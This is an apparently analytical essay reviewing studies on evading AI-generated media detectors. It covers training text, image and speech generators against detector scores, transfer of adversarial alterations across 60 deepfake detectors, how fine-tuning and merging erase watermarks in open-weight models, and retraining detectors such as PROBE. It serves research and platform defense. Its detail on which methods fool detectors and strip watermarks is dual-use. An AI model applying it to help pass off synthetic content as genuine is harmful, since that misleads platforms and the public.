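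The average score over many drafts does change smoothly. If a detector gives a "human" score of 0.3 to the version with "large" and 0.7 to the version with "big", the average is 0.460 before the change in weights and 0.456 after it. Reinforcement learning estimates the slope of this average from samples, using the identity

∇E[*r*(*y*)] = E[*r*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*)],

where *y* is a text, *r*(*y*) its score, and *p*(*y*) the probability that the model gives it. The right-hand side contains the detector's scores but not its derivative.

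Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, trained a language model without using detector scores. They had the model write its own versions of BBC news articles and scientific abstracts from their titles, then trained it to favour the human versions. They used direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs and needs no reward model. Each training set had between 6,000 and 7,500 pairs.

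They then tested four published detectors on the new output, using a macro-averaged F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On a test set that is half human and half generated, a detector that labels everything "human" gets 0.33. For news articles by Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, one detector fell from 0.99 to 0.33, which means it no longer distinguished human from generated text. The others fell from 0.94 to 0.79, from 0.76 to 0.40 and from 0.72 to 0.53. One round of training helped Gemma 2, a smaller model, much less, and the same four detectors' scores fell by between 0.03 and 0.10. One of them had scored only 0.37 on Gemma's news articles before the training, so its score had little room to fall.

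Performance at a low false-positive rate matters more to an operator. At a 1% false-positive rate, RADAR, the most robust detector, had caught 93% of Llama's articles. After Llama was trained, RADAR caught 62% or 32%, depending on how the researchers had chosen the pairs.

Human raters did no better than the weakened detectors. When shown a human article and a generated one, most raters identified the generated one 40% to 60% of the time, both before and after the generator's training. Pedrotti and colleagues take this as an indirect sign that the text remained coherent, but they did not assess its fluency or readability directly.

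Their linguistic analysis gives reason to doubt that the models had learned to write like people. They compared human and generated news articles on many features, such as sentence length and the mix of parts of speech, using a statistic that is higher when two groups are easier to separate. It was 0.763 before training and 0.764 after training on randomly chosen pairs. The detectors had become much worse even though the generated writing was no closer to human writing overall. Training on the pairs with the largest stylistic differences lowered the statistic to 0.714, a modest improvement.

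Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026), in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model on a detector's score. ELOQUENT is a research competition, and in one of its tasks, entrants try to produce text that unseen detectors will classify as human-written. The model was trained on a stand-in detector. Before training, 1 of 66 texts (1.5%) got past that detector, and after training, 65 of 66 (98.5%) did.

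That figure overstates the effect of the training, because the system could write several drafts of each text and use the detector to choose among them. With a single draft, the evasion rate was 59.1%, though with only 66 texts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 70%. This is still a large effect, and the single-draft rate is more relevant to somebody who can't check drafts against the detector first. The entry also did less well in the competition, where its two versions placed sixth and seventh against unseen detectors.

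After training, the average text shrank from 551 words to 374 and became easier to read. The share of distinct words fell from 48% to 41%, even though shorter texts normally have a higher share, and repeated three-word sequences rose from about 4% to 11%. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model succeeded by simplifying its language rather than by writing more like a human. Simple prose would be good enough for many purposes, including some harmful ones, but nobody rated the quality of these texts.

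LoRA worked less well than training all the weights. In the single-draft test, the best LoRA version evaded detection 30% of the time, and versions that had to stay close to the original model almost never evaded detection, even with several drafts. This slightly weakens the argument from cost, since LoRA is one of the things that make fine-tuning cheap. LoRA's poor results here probably don't reflect a general limit, because Pedrotti and colleagues used it for all their training and RealGen used it for images.

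### Speech and video

Comparable studies of audio and video are scarce. *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (Cui, Salvi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest for audio, and it covers speech. It reports that training a speech generator on a frozen detector raised that detector's equal error rate from 5.8% to 39.1%, and raised the rate of a detector not used in training from 0.85% to 21.1%. Twenty listeners rated the speech as more realistic than before. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings, and guessing gives 50%.

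These are large changes, but the conditions favoured the generator. The study covers one speech system, and the detectors were trained to recognize the original version's output. Almost any further training would have made the speech less like what the detectors were trained on. Cui and colleagues compared the result with the original system, not with one given the same amount of extra training for another purpose. Extra training might also account for some of the improvement listeners heard.

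In music, *Generative Adversarial Post-Training* is a near relative at best.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes an accompaniment model trained alongside a discriminator, but the discriminator scores the realism of chord sequences and is used to keep the music varied and well formed.

No published experiment appears to train a video generator to lower a forensic detector's score. *Human detectors are surprisingly powerful reward models* (2026) uses a reward that measures whether the people in a clip look and move plausibly, not a forensic detector's score. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) proposes using detectors as rewards for video generators as one direction for future research.

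### How much of the evidence concerns reward gradients

RealGen and the ELOQUENT entry used reinforcement learning, and Pedrotti and colleagues used pairs of texts, so there is little direct evidence on following a detector's gradient. Most of it comes from the speech study and from Cao and colleagues, who used the method to find training examples for a better detector.

The reinforcement-learning results on the training score probably carry over to reward-gradient fine-tuning, because both methods optimize the same score. If reinforcement learning can find pictures that a detector classifies as real, reward-gradient fine-tuning should find them too, since it has more information about the detector.

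It is less clear that output quality would hold up equally well. Hong and colleagues mention a hypothesis from earlier work that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's derivative directly and can exploit tiny irregularities in it. Some results fit this hypothesis. In *FAIL* (2026), reward gradients from a frozen preference model raised the preference score while two other benchmark scores fell significantly, and adding a judge that kept learning countered the problem. When Cao and colleagues trained on a detector's score without penalizing departures from the original pictures, the output's quality score was 0.01, compared with 4.37 with the penalty.

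Listeners in the speech study preferred the output, which suggests the opposite, but the training also kept the speech system's original quality objective. No one seems to have trained the same generator on the same detector by both methods, stopped both runs at the same evasion rate, and had people compare the results.

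## Whether evasion carries over to other detectors

Evasion in these experiments succeeded mostly against detectors the researchers could run themselves. Platforms usually keep their detectors private, so training against an open detector helps someone who posts fakes there only if the improvement carries over to the platform's detector.

Call the detector used to develop the evasion the source, and the one it has to get past the target. Transfer success, *a*, is the share of fakes the target used to flag that it now passes. Fakes that the target missed anyway don't count. If the target's detection rate was *d*, and the fakes it already missed stay missed, the new detection rate is

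*d*(1 − *a*).

RealGen and the speech study both raised the error of a detector held out of training. But an experiment with only one or two held-out detectors can't show why evasion transfers well in some cases and poorly in others. Showing that requires many detectors, and the studies that have used many detectors altered finished pictures instead of training generators.

### Sixty detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces that differed in backbone, pretraining and training data. The backbone is the large network that turns a picture into features for a classifier. Three of the six backbones were convolutional networks, which pass small filters over the picture, and three were transformers, which cut it into patches and relate the patches to one another. The backbones were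 pretrained on either ordinary photographs of objects or a face-recognition task. Each detector then learned from one of five sets of manipulated faces: swapped faces, faces made to copy somebody else's movements, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four kinds together.

For each of the 60 detectors, the researchers took 2,000 manipulated pictures and computed small alterations to make that detector classify the pictures as authentic. They did this once with a standard robustness test and once with a test that favours alterations that still work after the picture is slightly shifted or resized (the "shift test" below). They then ran every altered picture through the other 59 detectors, which gives 3,540 source-target pairs per test.

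The alterations succeeded against their source detector more than 99% of the time on average in both tests. They succeeded against other detectors an average of 7.2% of the time in the standard test and 19.5% in the shift test.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated an upper bound by checking, for each picture and target, whether any altered version from any source or test got through. When they excluded only the target itself as a source, at least one version got through for 96.4% of the pictures that the target had originally caught. The bound was still 64.5% when they also excluded sources that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of its manipulated pictures.

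| How the altered version is chosen | Standard test | Shift test |
|---|---|---|
| One source, averaged over all sources | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| Best source for each picture, close matches excluded | 29.7% | 62.6% |
| Best source for each picture, only the target excluded | 91.9% | 90.0% |

The averages and the bounds are both correct. Suppose alterations from each of ten sources get 7 pictures out of 100 past the target, so the average is 7%. If each source succeeds on a different seven pictures, 70 of the 100 have some version that gets through, and the bound is 70%. If all ten succeed on the same seven, the bound is 7%. A wide gap like the one in the table means that sources differ a lot, either in which pictures they succeed on or in how often they succeed.

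The average applies to an attacker who picks a source blindly and never learns how the target responded, while the bound applies to one who knows, for every picture, which version the target will pass. Even with close matches excluded, each target has 30 or 40 eligible sources, so two tests give 60 or 80 versions of every picture to choose from. The obvious way to find the right one is to try them on the target. On a platform, that would mean uploading many pictures, most of which would be flagged, and a system that counts flags by account would notice. Mamede and colleagues say that the bounds are not the performance to expect without feedback from the target.

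The rule that excludes close matches does not cover pretraining, so half of the eligible sources started from the same kind of pretraining as the target. The 64.5% is therefore not a figure for unrelated detectors.

The two assumptions lead to very different numbers of missed uploads. The detector on the hypothetical platform from earlier misses 1,000 of 10,000 generated uploads before any are altered. If every upload were altered and transfer succeeded at the average rates, it would miss about 1,600 or 2,800. At the upper bound of 64.5%, it would miss about 6,800. A small actor without feedback should expect results nearer the lower figures. A defender who measures transfer from one badly matched source could easily conclude that a detector is robust when it isn't.

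These detectors were not strong, however. Most did well on the kind of manipulation they had trained on, but their average AUC was 75% on a mixture of manipulations and 63% on faces from a different collection. Each configuration had only one training run, so some of the differences between detectors may be due to chance. A platform's detector, trained on far more data, could share fewer weaknesses with anything an outsider can download.

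### What related detectors have in common

Mamede and colleagues tested which similarities matter by comparing pairs of detectors that shared a feature with pairs that did not, holding the other features fixed. The table gives the increase in transfer success, in percentage points.

| Feature shared by source and target | Standard test | Shift test |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | +22.3 | +13.5 |
| Pretraining | +9.4 | +21.3 |
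| Training data | +3.2 | +19.0 |
| Architecture family, with different backbones | +3.7 | +7.1 |

Every kind of similarity raised transfer in both tests, but their ranking by effect differed between the tests. How alike two detectors are therefore depends on the kind of weakness the alterations exploit, and a single number can't capture it. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone react to small changes in similar ways, and that training on shared data leads different networks to rely on the same unreliable cues. They did not look inside the networks to check either explanation.

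The pretraining result seems to me the important one for defenders, because it concerns something that happens before anyone starts building a detector.

Even if a detector's builders choose their own training images and design their own classifier, the detector may still inherit weaknesses from a network that someone else trained for another purpose.

Eddoubi and colleagues found a cruder version of the same pattern in RAID, which covers published detectors of wholly generated images. Three of the seven detectors in their main experiment use CLIP, a public model trained to match pictures with captions. Images altered to mislead one of these three cut the AUC of the other two by at least 78%, but cut the AUC of two convolutional detectors by no more than 5.5%. Images altered to mislead either of those convolutional detectors cut the other's AUC by more than 90%, but cut the AUC of two of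 the three CLIP-based detectors by less than 10%. For every detector used as the source, at least one of the others was almost unaffected.

These percentages aren't directly comparable to those from the 60-detector study, because these are relative drops in AUC. A detector that falls from 0.99 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing, has dropped by 49%. Eddoubi and colleagues also altered the genuine photographs to make them look generated. Someone trying to get a fake past a platform can't alter other people's photographs, so the RAID figures probably overstate what they would gain.

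Transfer was broader when the alterations targeted several detectors at once. When they targeted six detectors in a group of seven, the seventh's AUC fell by between 55% and 98%. Detectors outside the group generally lost less. Of the nine that Eddoubi and colleagues tested, seven lost between 13% and 28%, and the other two lost 63% and 81%. They also tested two commercial detectors on 50 generated images. One detector's detection rate fell from 66% to zero, and the other's fell from 60% to 44%. With so few images, this test shows little more than that commercial detectors aren't immune.

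This matters to platforms because many detectors now use the same large public vision models as their backbones. Developers freeze the backbone's weights and train only a small classifier on its output, which saves computing and works well with few examples. In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) describe this as the prevailing approach. They found that knowing a detector's backbone was often nearly as useful to an attacker as full access, though attacks succeeded less often when the backbones differed.

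If that is right, keeping the small classifier secret protects a platform less than one would hope, since anyone can download the backbone that supplies its features. Shared backbones also make detectors more likely to fail on the same pictures. Suppose evasive pictures get past each of two detectors 30% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, only 9% of the pictures get past both. If the same pictures fool both, 30% still get through, and the second detector adds false positives without catching any more evasive pictures. Similarly, a picture that passes on one platform is more likely to pass on another whose detector uses the same backbone.

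A platform can respond by combining detectors from different families, which adds some false positives, or by training the backbone further for detection instead of freezing it. Further training may not prevent evasion, because Mamede and colleagues conclude that it does not erase the sensitivities a network acquired in pretraining. They propose testing whether more robust pretraining would help.

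### From altered pictures to fine-tuned generators

None of these studies trained a generator, so their percentages are not forecasts for one. There is still a mathematical connection. Let *g*ₛ and *g*ₜ be the derivatives, with respect to the pixels, of the scores by which the source and the target rate a picture as real. A small step of size *η* along *g*ₛ changes the target's score by approximately

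*η* (*g*ₛ · *g*ₜ).

The change is positive when the two detectors respond to the same pixels in the same direction. In reward-gradient fine-tuning, the derivative passes back through the generator to its weights. If *J* = ∂*x*/∂*θ* describes how the weights affect the pixels, a small step changes the target's score on that picture by approximately

*η* (*g*ₛ*J* · *g*ₜ*J*).

Both expressions depend on the same agreement between detectors, but the second counts only agreement on changes that the generator's weights can produce. This is a reason to expect the general pattern to carry over, with more transfer between detectors that share a backbone, pretraining or data. However, the approximation holds only for small steps, so it may not hold over a full training run, which takes many.

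Fine-tuning a generator could produce more or less transfer than altering finished pictures. An alteration can be fitted to a single picture pixel by pixel, whereas a generator uses the same weights for every prompt and can't tailor its evasion as finely. On the other hand, a generator can change things that a faint alteration can't, such as the texture of skin or the shape of a hand. If it stops producing a visible flaw, every detector that relies on that flaw loses evidence, whatever its backbone. RealGen's gain on its held-out detector might partly reflect such a change.

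Changes of that sort should also survive recompression better. When Eddoubi and colleagues recompressed their altered images, the damage to the CLIP-based detectors shrank from between 87% and 98% to between 45% and 67%, though the damage to the convolutional ones mostly persisted. Recompression won't restore the oily shine to a face, but it could well disturb a fine-tuned generator's fainter changes. It also destroys some of the traces that detectors depend on, so the net effect is hard to predict.

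The upper bound carries over least to other detectors. It depends on choosing among dozens of versions of one picture with perfect knowledge of the target detector. Someone with a fine-tuned generator can make many versions, but without the target's output they have to choose among them using another detector's score.

### What happened to a fine-tuned text generator

In the ELOQUENT competition, Tommasel and Rodriguez used a stand-in detector to choose among up to ten drafts of each text. The stand-in was a smaller version of a leading detector from the previous year's contest, and they expected the new detectors to rely on similar regularities in the text. Entrants to PAN, a companion competition, supplied the new detectors, an arrangement that *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) calls "builder–breaker".

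The entry placed only sixth against these unseen detectors, with a score of 0.320 (lower is better). The winner scored 0.144 and the tenth-place entry 0.926. A second version, trained with LoRA, placed seventh with 0.338. The two versions had been further apart on the stand-in, at 98.5% and 80.3%, so much of the advantage of fuller training seems to have disappeared on unfamiliar detectors. Tommasel and Rodriguez conclude that the model had probably learned patterns that specifically exploit the stand-in.

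The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares evaders with one another. An entry could place sixth with a high evasion rate if the five above it did better, and the score is not an evasion rate. The pair also did not enter the untrained version of their model, so it is unknown how much of the improvement carried over. The ranking does show that training on a detector was not the most effective approach among the entries. Galat and Rizoiu (2026) report in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* that their entries took the top five places using prompts and selection among drafts, without training a generator to evade detection.

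Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Detector-Evasive LLM Paraphrasing via Constrained Policy Optimization* that evasion partly carried over to other detectors, but where it was strongest depended largely on which detector was used as the reward.

The third premise therefore holds in part. A generator trained to evade one detector will often get somewhat better at evading others, and probably more so if they are similar to the first. But the improvement is uneven, and a small actor who doesn't know which detectors a platform uses can't choose a similar one to train on or test the result against them before posting.

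## Watermarks in models whose weights anyone can change

Watermarking means hiding information about an object within the object itself. The word comes from papermaking. Italian papermakers of the 13th century used wire moulds that left thin patches in the sheet, visible against the light (Fernandez, 2025, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*). In a generated picture, the hidden information is usually a string of bits spread faintly across the pixels. In generated text, it is a slight preference for some words over others.

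Unlike a forensic classifier, a watermark detector looks for a signal that somebody chose in advance, so its designer can sometimes calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from examples. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, hide a 48-bit message in each picture and flag a picture if enough of the bits match. They process the detector's output so that an unmarked picture gives what amounts to 48 coin flips. The chance that at least 41 of them match by luck is

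Σ C(48, *k*) / 2⁴⁸, summed over *k* = 41 to 48,

or about 1 in 3.2 million. On the hypothetical platform from earlier, 990,000 genuine uploads would produce 0.3 wrong flags on average, compared with 9,900 for a detector with a 1% false-positive rate.

A watermark detector also usually depends on a secret. For text, this is often a key, a number that determines which words the generator favours. For images, the developer may keep the whole detector private. Without the secret, an outsider can't compute a score to use as a training reward.

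A watermark in a model's weights is learned behavior, so further training for an unrelated purpose can gradually erase it, even if the watermark appears to offer good protection against the kind of fine-tuning described so far. Weak transfer between detectors limits evasion of forensic classifiers, but it doesn't prevent this kind of removal, because the person doing the training doesn't need a detector.

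### Where the mark sits

The simplest way to watermark a generated image is to alter its pixels after the generator has finished. The original open release of Stable Diffusion did this, and Fernandez and colleagues point out that a user could turn off watermarking by disabling a single line of code.

Software around the model can also add the mark during generation. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) steers the denoising process toward pictures from which a watermark decoder can read the message, without changing the generator's weights. Text services can similarly bias the choice of each next word. This suits a company that runs the generator on its own servers. But anyone who downloads the weights can run them with other software that leaves out the mark.

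Developers of an open release can therefore rely only on a watermark that they have trained or edited into the weights, so that ordinary software produces marked output. They have a reason to try this because regulators increasingly expect generated content to be marked.

### Stable Signature

Stable Signature (Fernandez et al.) is the best-known watermark of this kind for images. It works on generators that produce a compressed image and then expand it with a decoder.

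The developer first trains two networks together. One hides a random message in a picture, and the other, the extractor, reads it back after cropping, compression and similar changes. The developer then discards the first network and freezes the extractor.

Next, the developer chooses one fixed message and fine-tunes the decoder to minimize

*L* = *L*ₘ + *λL*ᵢ.

Here *L*ₘ is small when the extractor recovers the chosen message from the decoder's picture, *L*ᵢ is small when the picture looks like the one the original decoder would have made, and *λ* balances the two. This is essentially reward-gradient fine-tuning used to aid detection, with the extractor as the reward model. It is quick because the gradient passes only through the decoder, not through the denoising steps. Once the extractor exists, embedding a message takes 100 training steps, fewer than 500 pictures and about one minute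 on one GPU, which costs about 17 cents at $10 per GPU-hour.

At a calculated false-positive rate of one in a billion, the extractor detected the watermark in 99% of unaltered pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their original area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and compressed. The best forensic method Fernandez and colleagues knew of at the time caught about half of generated pictures at a false-positive rate of one in a hundred.

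Watermarking the decoder leaves the denoising network unchanged. DRaFT and similar methods fine-tune the denoising network, so someone who used them to get pictures past a forensic classifier, and didn't change the decoder, should in principle still produce watermarked pictures.

Fernandez and colleagues also tested whether further training of the decoder would erase the mark. They reported that the pictures became visibly flawed before the message became much harder to read. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning could remove the mark while preserving image quality, in *Stable Signature is Unstable*.

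### Image marks built to last

Later watermarks are designed to survive changes to the weights. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the decoder and encode a 48-bit message in its settings. During training, they find the small change to the weights that would damage the message most, and teach the decoder to keep the message readable despite that change.

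After 10,000 steps of further training, their extractor still read more than 90% of the bits correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Stable Signature and two other earlier methods held up much less well in the same test. An accuracy of exactly 90% would leave about nine pictures in ten with at least 41 matching bits, if the errors were independent. (They probably aren't, since some pictures are harder to mark than others.)

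This is an improvement, but the further training only dropped the part of the objective that maintains the message. It did not train the model to remove the message. The result is therefore good evidence about people who adapt a model for their own purposes, but weaker evidence about someone who tries to erase the watermark.

The design is for developers who give each customer a differently marked copy to trace leaks. Combining two such copies weakened the message under every method Fei and colleagues tested, including their own, and detection fell to between 41% and 53%. With their method, though, the combined model also made much worse pictures. The risk from combining copies matters less for an ordinary open release, where everyone downloads the same copy.

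Some researchers put the mark in the LoRA add-ons that people train and share. *AuthenLoRA* (2025) describes building a mark into the training of an add-on for a particular style. *LoRA-Key* (2026) describes a reusable mark and reports that it stays readable after further fine-tuning and when users combine several add-ons. Both are meant to help artists and developers prove ownership. They depend on the add-on's maker wanting a mark, and someone who trains an add-on to evade detection presumably doesn't want one.

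### Text marks and ordinary fine-tuning

A common text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to pick a new set of "green" tokens at every position. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and the software adds 2 to the raw score of each green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*², or about 7.4. Where many words would fit equally well, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%, so a passage of 200 tokens contains about 142 green ones instead of 50. In practice the shift is smaller, because often only one or two words fit. A detector with the key counts the green tokens, which readers without the key don't notice.

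Developers usually put this watermark into the weights by training the model to imitate its own watermarked output. In *Can you Finetune your Binoculars?*, Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues (2025) instead train a text generator and its detector together. They say there are trade-offs among robustness, natural wording and task performance.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) argue that watermarks in open-source models must be durable, meaning they stay detectable after users modify the model in ordinary ways. They tested five watermarks on Llama 2, an open-weight language model. Most survived quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. None survived full fine-tuning on general web text.

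Three newer designs aim to do better:

- Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMarkX*, let the rule for favouring tokens adapt during training to what the model can learn, and train the model to resist the changes most likely to erase the mark.
- Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, address merging, in which users combine the weights of several models. At each training step they blend the marked model with the unmarked original and train the blend to carry the mark.
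- Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, edit only the model's last layer, which converts its internal state into scores for each token. They design the edit so that passages with similar meanings favour similar tokens, which helps the mark survive paraphrasing.

Before any fine-tuning, every watermark in the table had a detection rate of at least 98% on general text, except one of the five that Gloaguen and colleagues tested, which had a rate of 81%.

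| Study | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | False-positive rate | Detection afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | General web text | News | 5% | 10–29% |
| Xue and colleagues | Maths | General web text | 5% | 37% |
| Scharff and colleagues | One subject or language | The same one | 1% | about 15–25% |
| Scharff and colleagues | One subject or language | Others | 1% | about 28–40% |
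| Bakshi and colleagues | Instructions with answers | News | 1% | 100% |
| Bakshi and colleagues | Instructions with answers | Answers to instructions | 1% | 70% |

The models and the amount of training differ between designs, so the table can't be used to rank them, but it shows that a watermark fades fastest in the kind of text the user trains on. A model tuned on German may still watermark its English detectably while the watermark in most of its German text goes undetected. A text generator trained to write news that evades forensic classifiers would probably lose some of its watermark too, starting with its news writing.

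Xue and colleagues suggest that the watermark fades because human text has no preference for green tokens, so each training example drawn from it pulls the model slightly away from that preference. The watermark lasted when they fine-tuned on watermarked text. Their own design slows the loss but doesn't stop it. Detection fell from 99% to 70% after 300 steps and to 37% after 1,500, while detection with the best earlier method fell to 48% and then 23%.

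Training on more marked text also helps the watermark survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small older model, on about 9 billion marked tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After fine-tuning on maths, detection on general text at a 1% false-positive rate was 81%, compared with 48% for the usual amount. Detection was 91% when the model was trained only on marked text from the start. Doing this for a large model would be expensive. Fine-tuning on general web text also still cut detection to around 60%.

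LoRA damages watermarks less than full fine-tuning does. In the tests on Llama 2, training on maths with LoRA left detection on general text at 95% or more for four of the five watermarks, whereas full fine-tuning left it at 69% or less for all five. Because LoRA is cheaper, some people who modify models on a small budget will keep a watermark without meaning to.

*R-CoT* (2026) reports detection rates above 95% after fine-tuning on maths, but its watermark appears only when a prompt contains certain trigger words. An owner can use the watermark to prove that a model is a copy, but it wouldn't help a platform tell whether an ordinary post came from that model.

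### Whom a mark in open weights can bind

These marks are hard to rely on because anyone who has the weights can go on training them for as long as they like, and the developer can't take the file back. If ordinary fine-tuning weakens most text marks by accident, they seem unlikely to survive someone who is trying to remove them. There is not yet a strong published test of deliberate removal for the better image marks. The developer's main advantage is that someone who modifies the model without knowing the watermark's secret can't easily check whether the mark is gone, unless the developer offers a public detector.

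The usual defense of these watermarks is that most users won't try to remove them. Suppose that all 10,000 generated uploads on the hypothetical platform come from marked models, 9,000 from unchanged copies and 1,000 from modified ones. If the detector catches 99% of the first group and 20% of the second, it catches 9,110 in all. Of the 890 it misses, 800 come from modified copies. The detector would catch most of the generated uploads, and if the mark is as good as Stable Signature's, it would do so with a false-positive rate far lower than forensic classifiers can achieve. Other methods would have far fewer uploads left to catch, but these would be the most harmful ones, since people planning fraud have more reason than others to modify a generator.

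I find the reply convincing for images but less so for text, because many people who change nothing themselves run a model that someone else has changed. As evidence that sharing edited models is common, Gloaguen and colleagues cite almost 200,000 models on the hosting site Hugging Face, with more than 200 million downloads. Scharff and colleagues count over 40,000 merged models on the site. The people who made these models and the people who use them may have had no interest in evading detection.

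Secret keys also make it awkward to cover many models at once. A platform would need a separate detector for each marked model, or would have to send uploads to each developer, and the false positives would add up. If 100 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human text, independently of one another, together they would flag 63% of it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A hundred image detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1 in 3.2 million, would together wrongly flag about one photograph in 32,000. Text detectors would need far stricter thresholds, which would lower their already modest detection rates after fine-tuning. Setting such a threshold is even harder for OpenStamp, whose detector compares a text's likelihood under the marked model and the original one. The typical result for unmarked text depends on the text's source, so no single calculation gives the false-positive rate.

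### Removal, forgery and absence

Removing a watermark causes a detector to miss generated content. Someone can remove it from a finished file, for instance by paraphrasing a text, or from the model, which affects everything the model produces from then on. Durability concerns only removal from the model, so a watermark that survives fine-tuning can still disappear from a paragraph when somebody rewrites it.

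Forgery puts a mark on content that the model never made. A forger could discredit a genuine photograph by making it look generated or, if every customer has a different message, frame another customer. Fernandez and colleagues warn that somebody who obtained the extractor could forge marks, which is one reason to keep it private. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor problem for open language models, since anybody can get such a model to write something harmful with an authentic mark. The mark then shows which model wrote the text without implying that the developer approved of it.

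Someone who wants unmarked output needs no technical skill, because they can choose a generator that never had a watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues warned in 2025 that if open language models kept closing the gap with closed ones, malicious users would be able to use them to avoid watermarked commercial services and still get high-quality text. OpenStamp can't protect a model that is already public, because it works only if the developer keeps the original weights private. Even a design without that restriction would do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded. Watermarks in open weights could become useful only gradually, as marked models replace unmarked ones, and only if the unmarked ones come to seem dated enough that people stop using them.

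## Retraining detectors and controlling access to them

Once a generator has learned to evade a detector, its output keeps the same traces until someone trains the generator again. In the meantime, a defender can collect some of that output and train a new detector on it. According to the fifth premise, defenders won't retrain fast enough to matter, and controlling who can use a detector won't help much either.

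### A classifier that caught up

Chai, Bau and colleagues (2020), in *What makes fake images detectable?*, tested the first half of this on a generative adversarial network that draws faces. Their classifier scored small patches of a picture separately and averaged the results, and it recognized the generator's faces with 100% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the generator to make the classifier label its faces as real, while using the network's usual discriminator to keep the faces plausible. The faces looked much the same, but the classifier's accuracy fell below 65%. If half of the test pictures were genuine and the classifier still labeled all of those correctly, it missed more than 70% of the fakes.

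Detection accuracy recovered when a new classifier was trained on faces from the altered generator. The new classifier relied less on the background than the old one and more on facial features. Chai and colleagues suggest that a generator can easily clean up a plain background, but that complex textures such as hair still contain detectable traces. Training the generator against the old classifier had removed the traces that classifier used most but left others.

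Even the old classifier kept some of its ability to detect synthetic pictures. Its performance fell less on a measure that uses its ranking of pictures instead of a fixed threshold, so a defender could have recovered some of the loss by moving the threshold.

The conditions favoured the defender, because Chai and colleagues knew which generator had changed and could make as many labelled examples as they liked. They also stopped after one round, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the generator had then been trained against the new classifier too.

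Another result in the same paper shows how retraining can go wrong. A classifier trained on one generator's faces scored 52% on average precision, a ranking measure, when tested on a newer generator. The score rose to 100% when the researchers saved real and fake pictures in different file formats for both training and testing, because the classifier had learned to recognize the format. A defender who gathers evasive fakes from a messaging app and genuine photographs from an archive could easily make this mistake. The new detector would score well on data collected the same way but would mislabel genuine photographs from the app as fake.

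### PROBE

A defender can also look for a detector's weak spots before anyone exploits them. In PROBE, Cao and colleagues start with a detector trained on photographs and one generator's ordinary output. They add a LoRA adapter to that generator and use Deep Reward Tuning to make it produce images that the detector classifies as real, with a penalty for departing from the generator's original output. They save 20,000 images during this tuning.

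They label all of these pictures as fake, add an equal number of photographs with matching captions, and continue the detector's training. Each step draws equally on the old training data and the new pictures, and minimizes

*L* = ½ *L*(old) + ½ *L*(new),

where each *L* is the detector's classification error on that half. Keeping the old data in the mix should help the detector remember what it already recognized.

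Cao and colleagues did this with two detectors, one built on ResNet-50, a fairly small convolutional network, and the other on DINOv2, a large public vision model. They tested both on seven image datasets, most of them from generators not used in the training. The table gives balanced accuracy before and after PROBE.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all seven collections | 63.5% → 78.1% | 87.4% → 93.9% |
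| Average of the four collections from social media and art sites | 60% → 75% | 86% → 92% |
| FLUX pictures only | 55.0% → 76.8% | 49.3% → 66.8% |
| BigGAN pictures only | 50.0% → 49.4% | 80.2% → 95.0% |

Extra training pictures alone would account for about a third of PROBE's improvement. On five of the collections, the ResNet-50 detector initially averaged 62.9%, and PROBE raised this to 76.0%. Training the detector instead on ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures made from the same prompts raised the average to 67.5%, and training it on finished pictures with adversarial changes to their pixels raised it to 70.6%.

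The method also doesn't need a huge number of pictures. With 5,000 instead of 20,000, the average across the seven collections still rose by 12.2 points, compared with 14.6 for the full set.

The stronger detector still did worse on FLUX than on the other five generators in the same collection, scoring at least 97% on each of those five. DDA, a detector from another group, scored 78.1% on the FLUX pictures. The weakness matters because FLUX is the family that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned for RealGen. The ResNet-50 detector's failure on BigGAN is easier to explain, because BigGAN is an older generator whose pictures contain a grid-like pattern that PROBE's pictures lack, so the detector couldn't learn that pattern from the new training data.

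A test with Realistic Vision is more relevant to the problem of modified models. Realistic Vision is a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on high-quality pictures to make its output more photorealistic. Most detectors did much worse on its images than on the original model's, even with the same prompts and settings, but PROBE's detector still did well. Realistic Vision's maker did not train it against a detector, so the result concerns ordinary fine-tuning.

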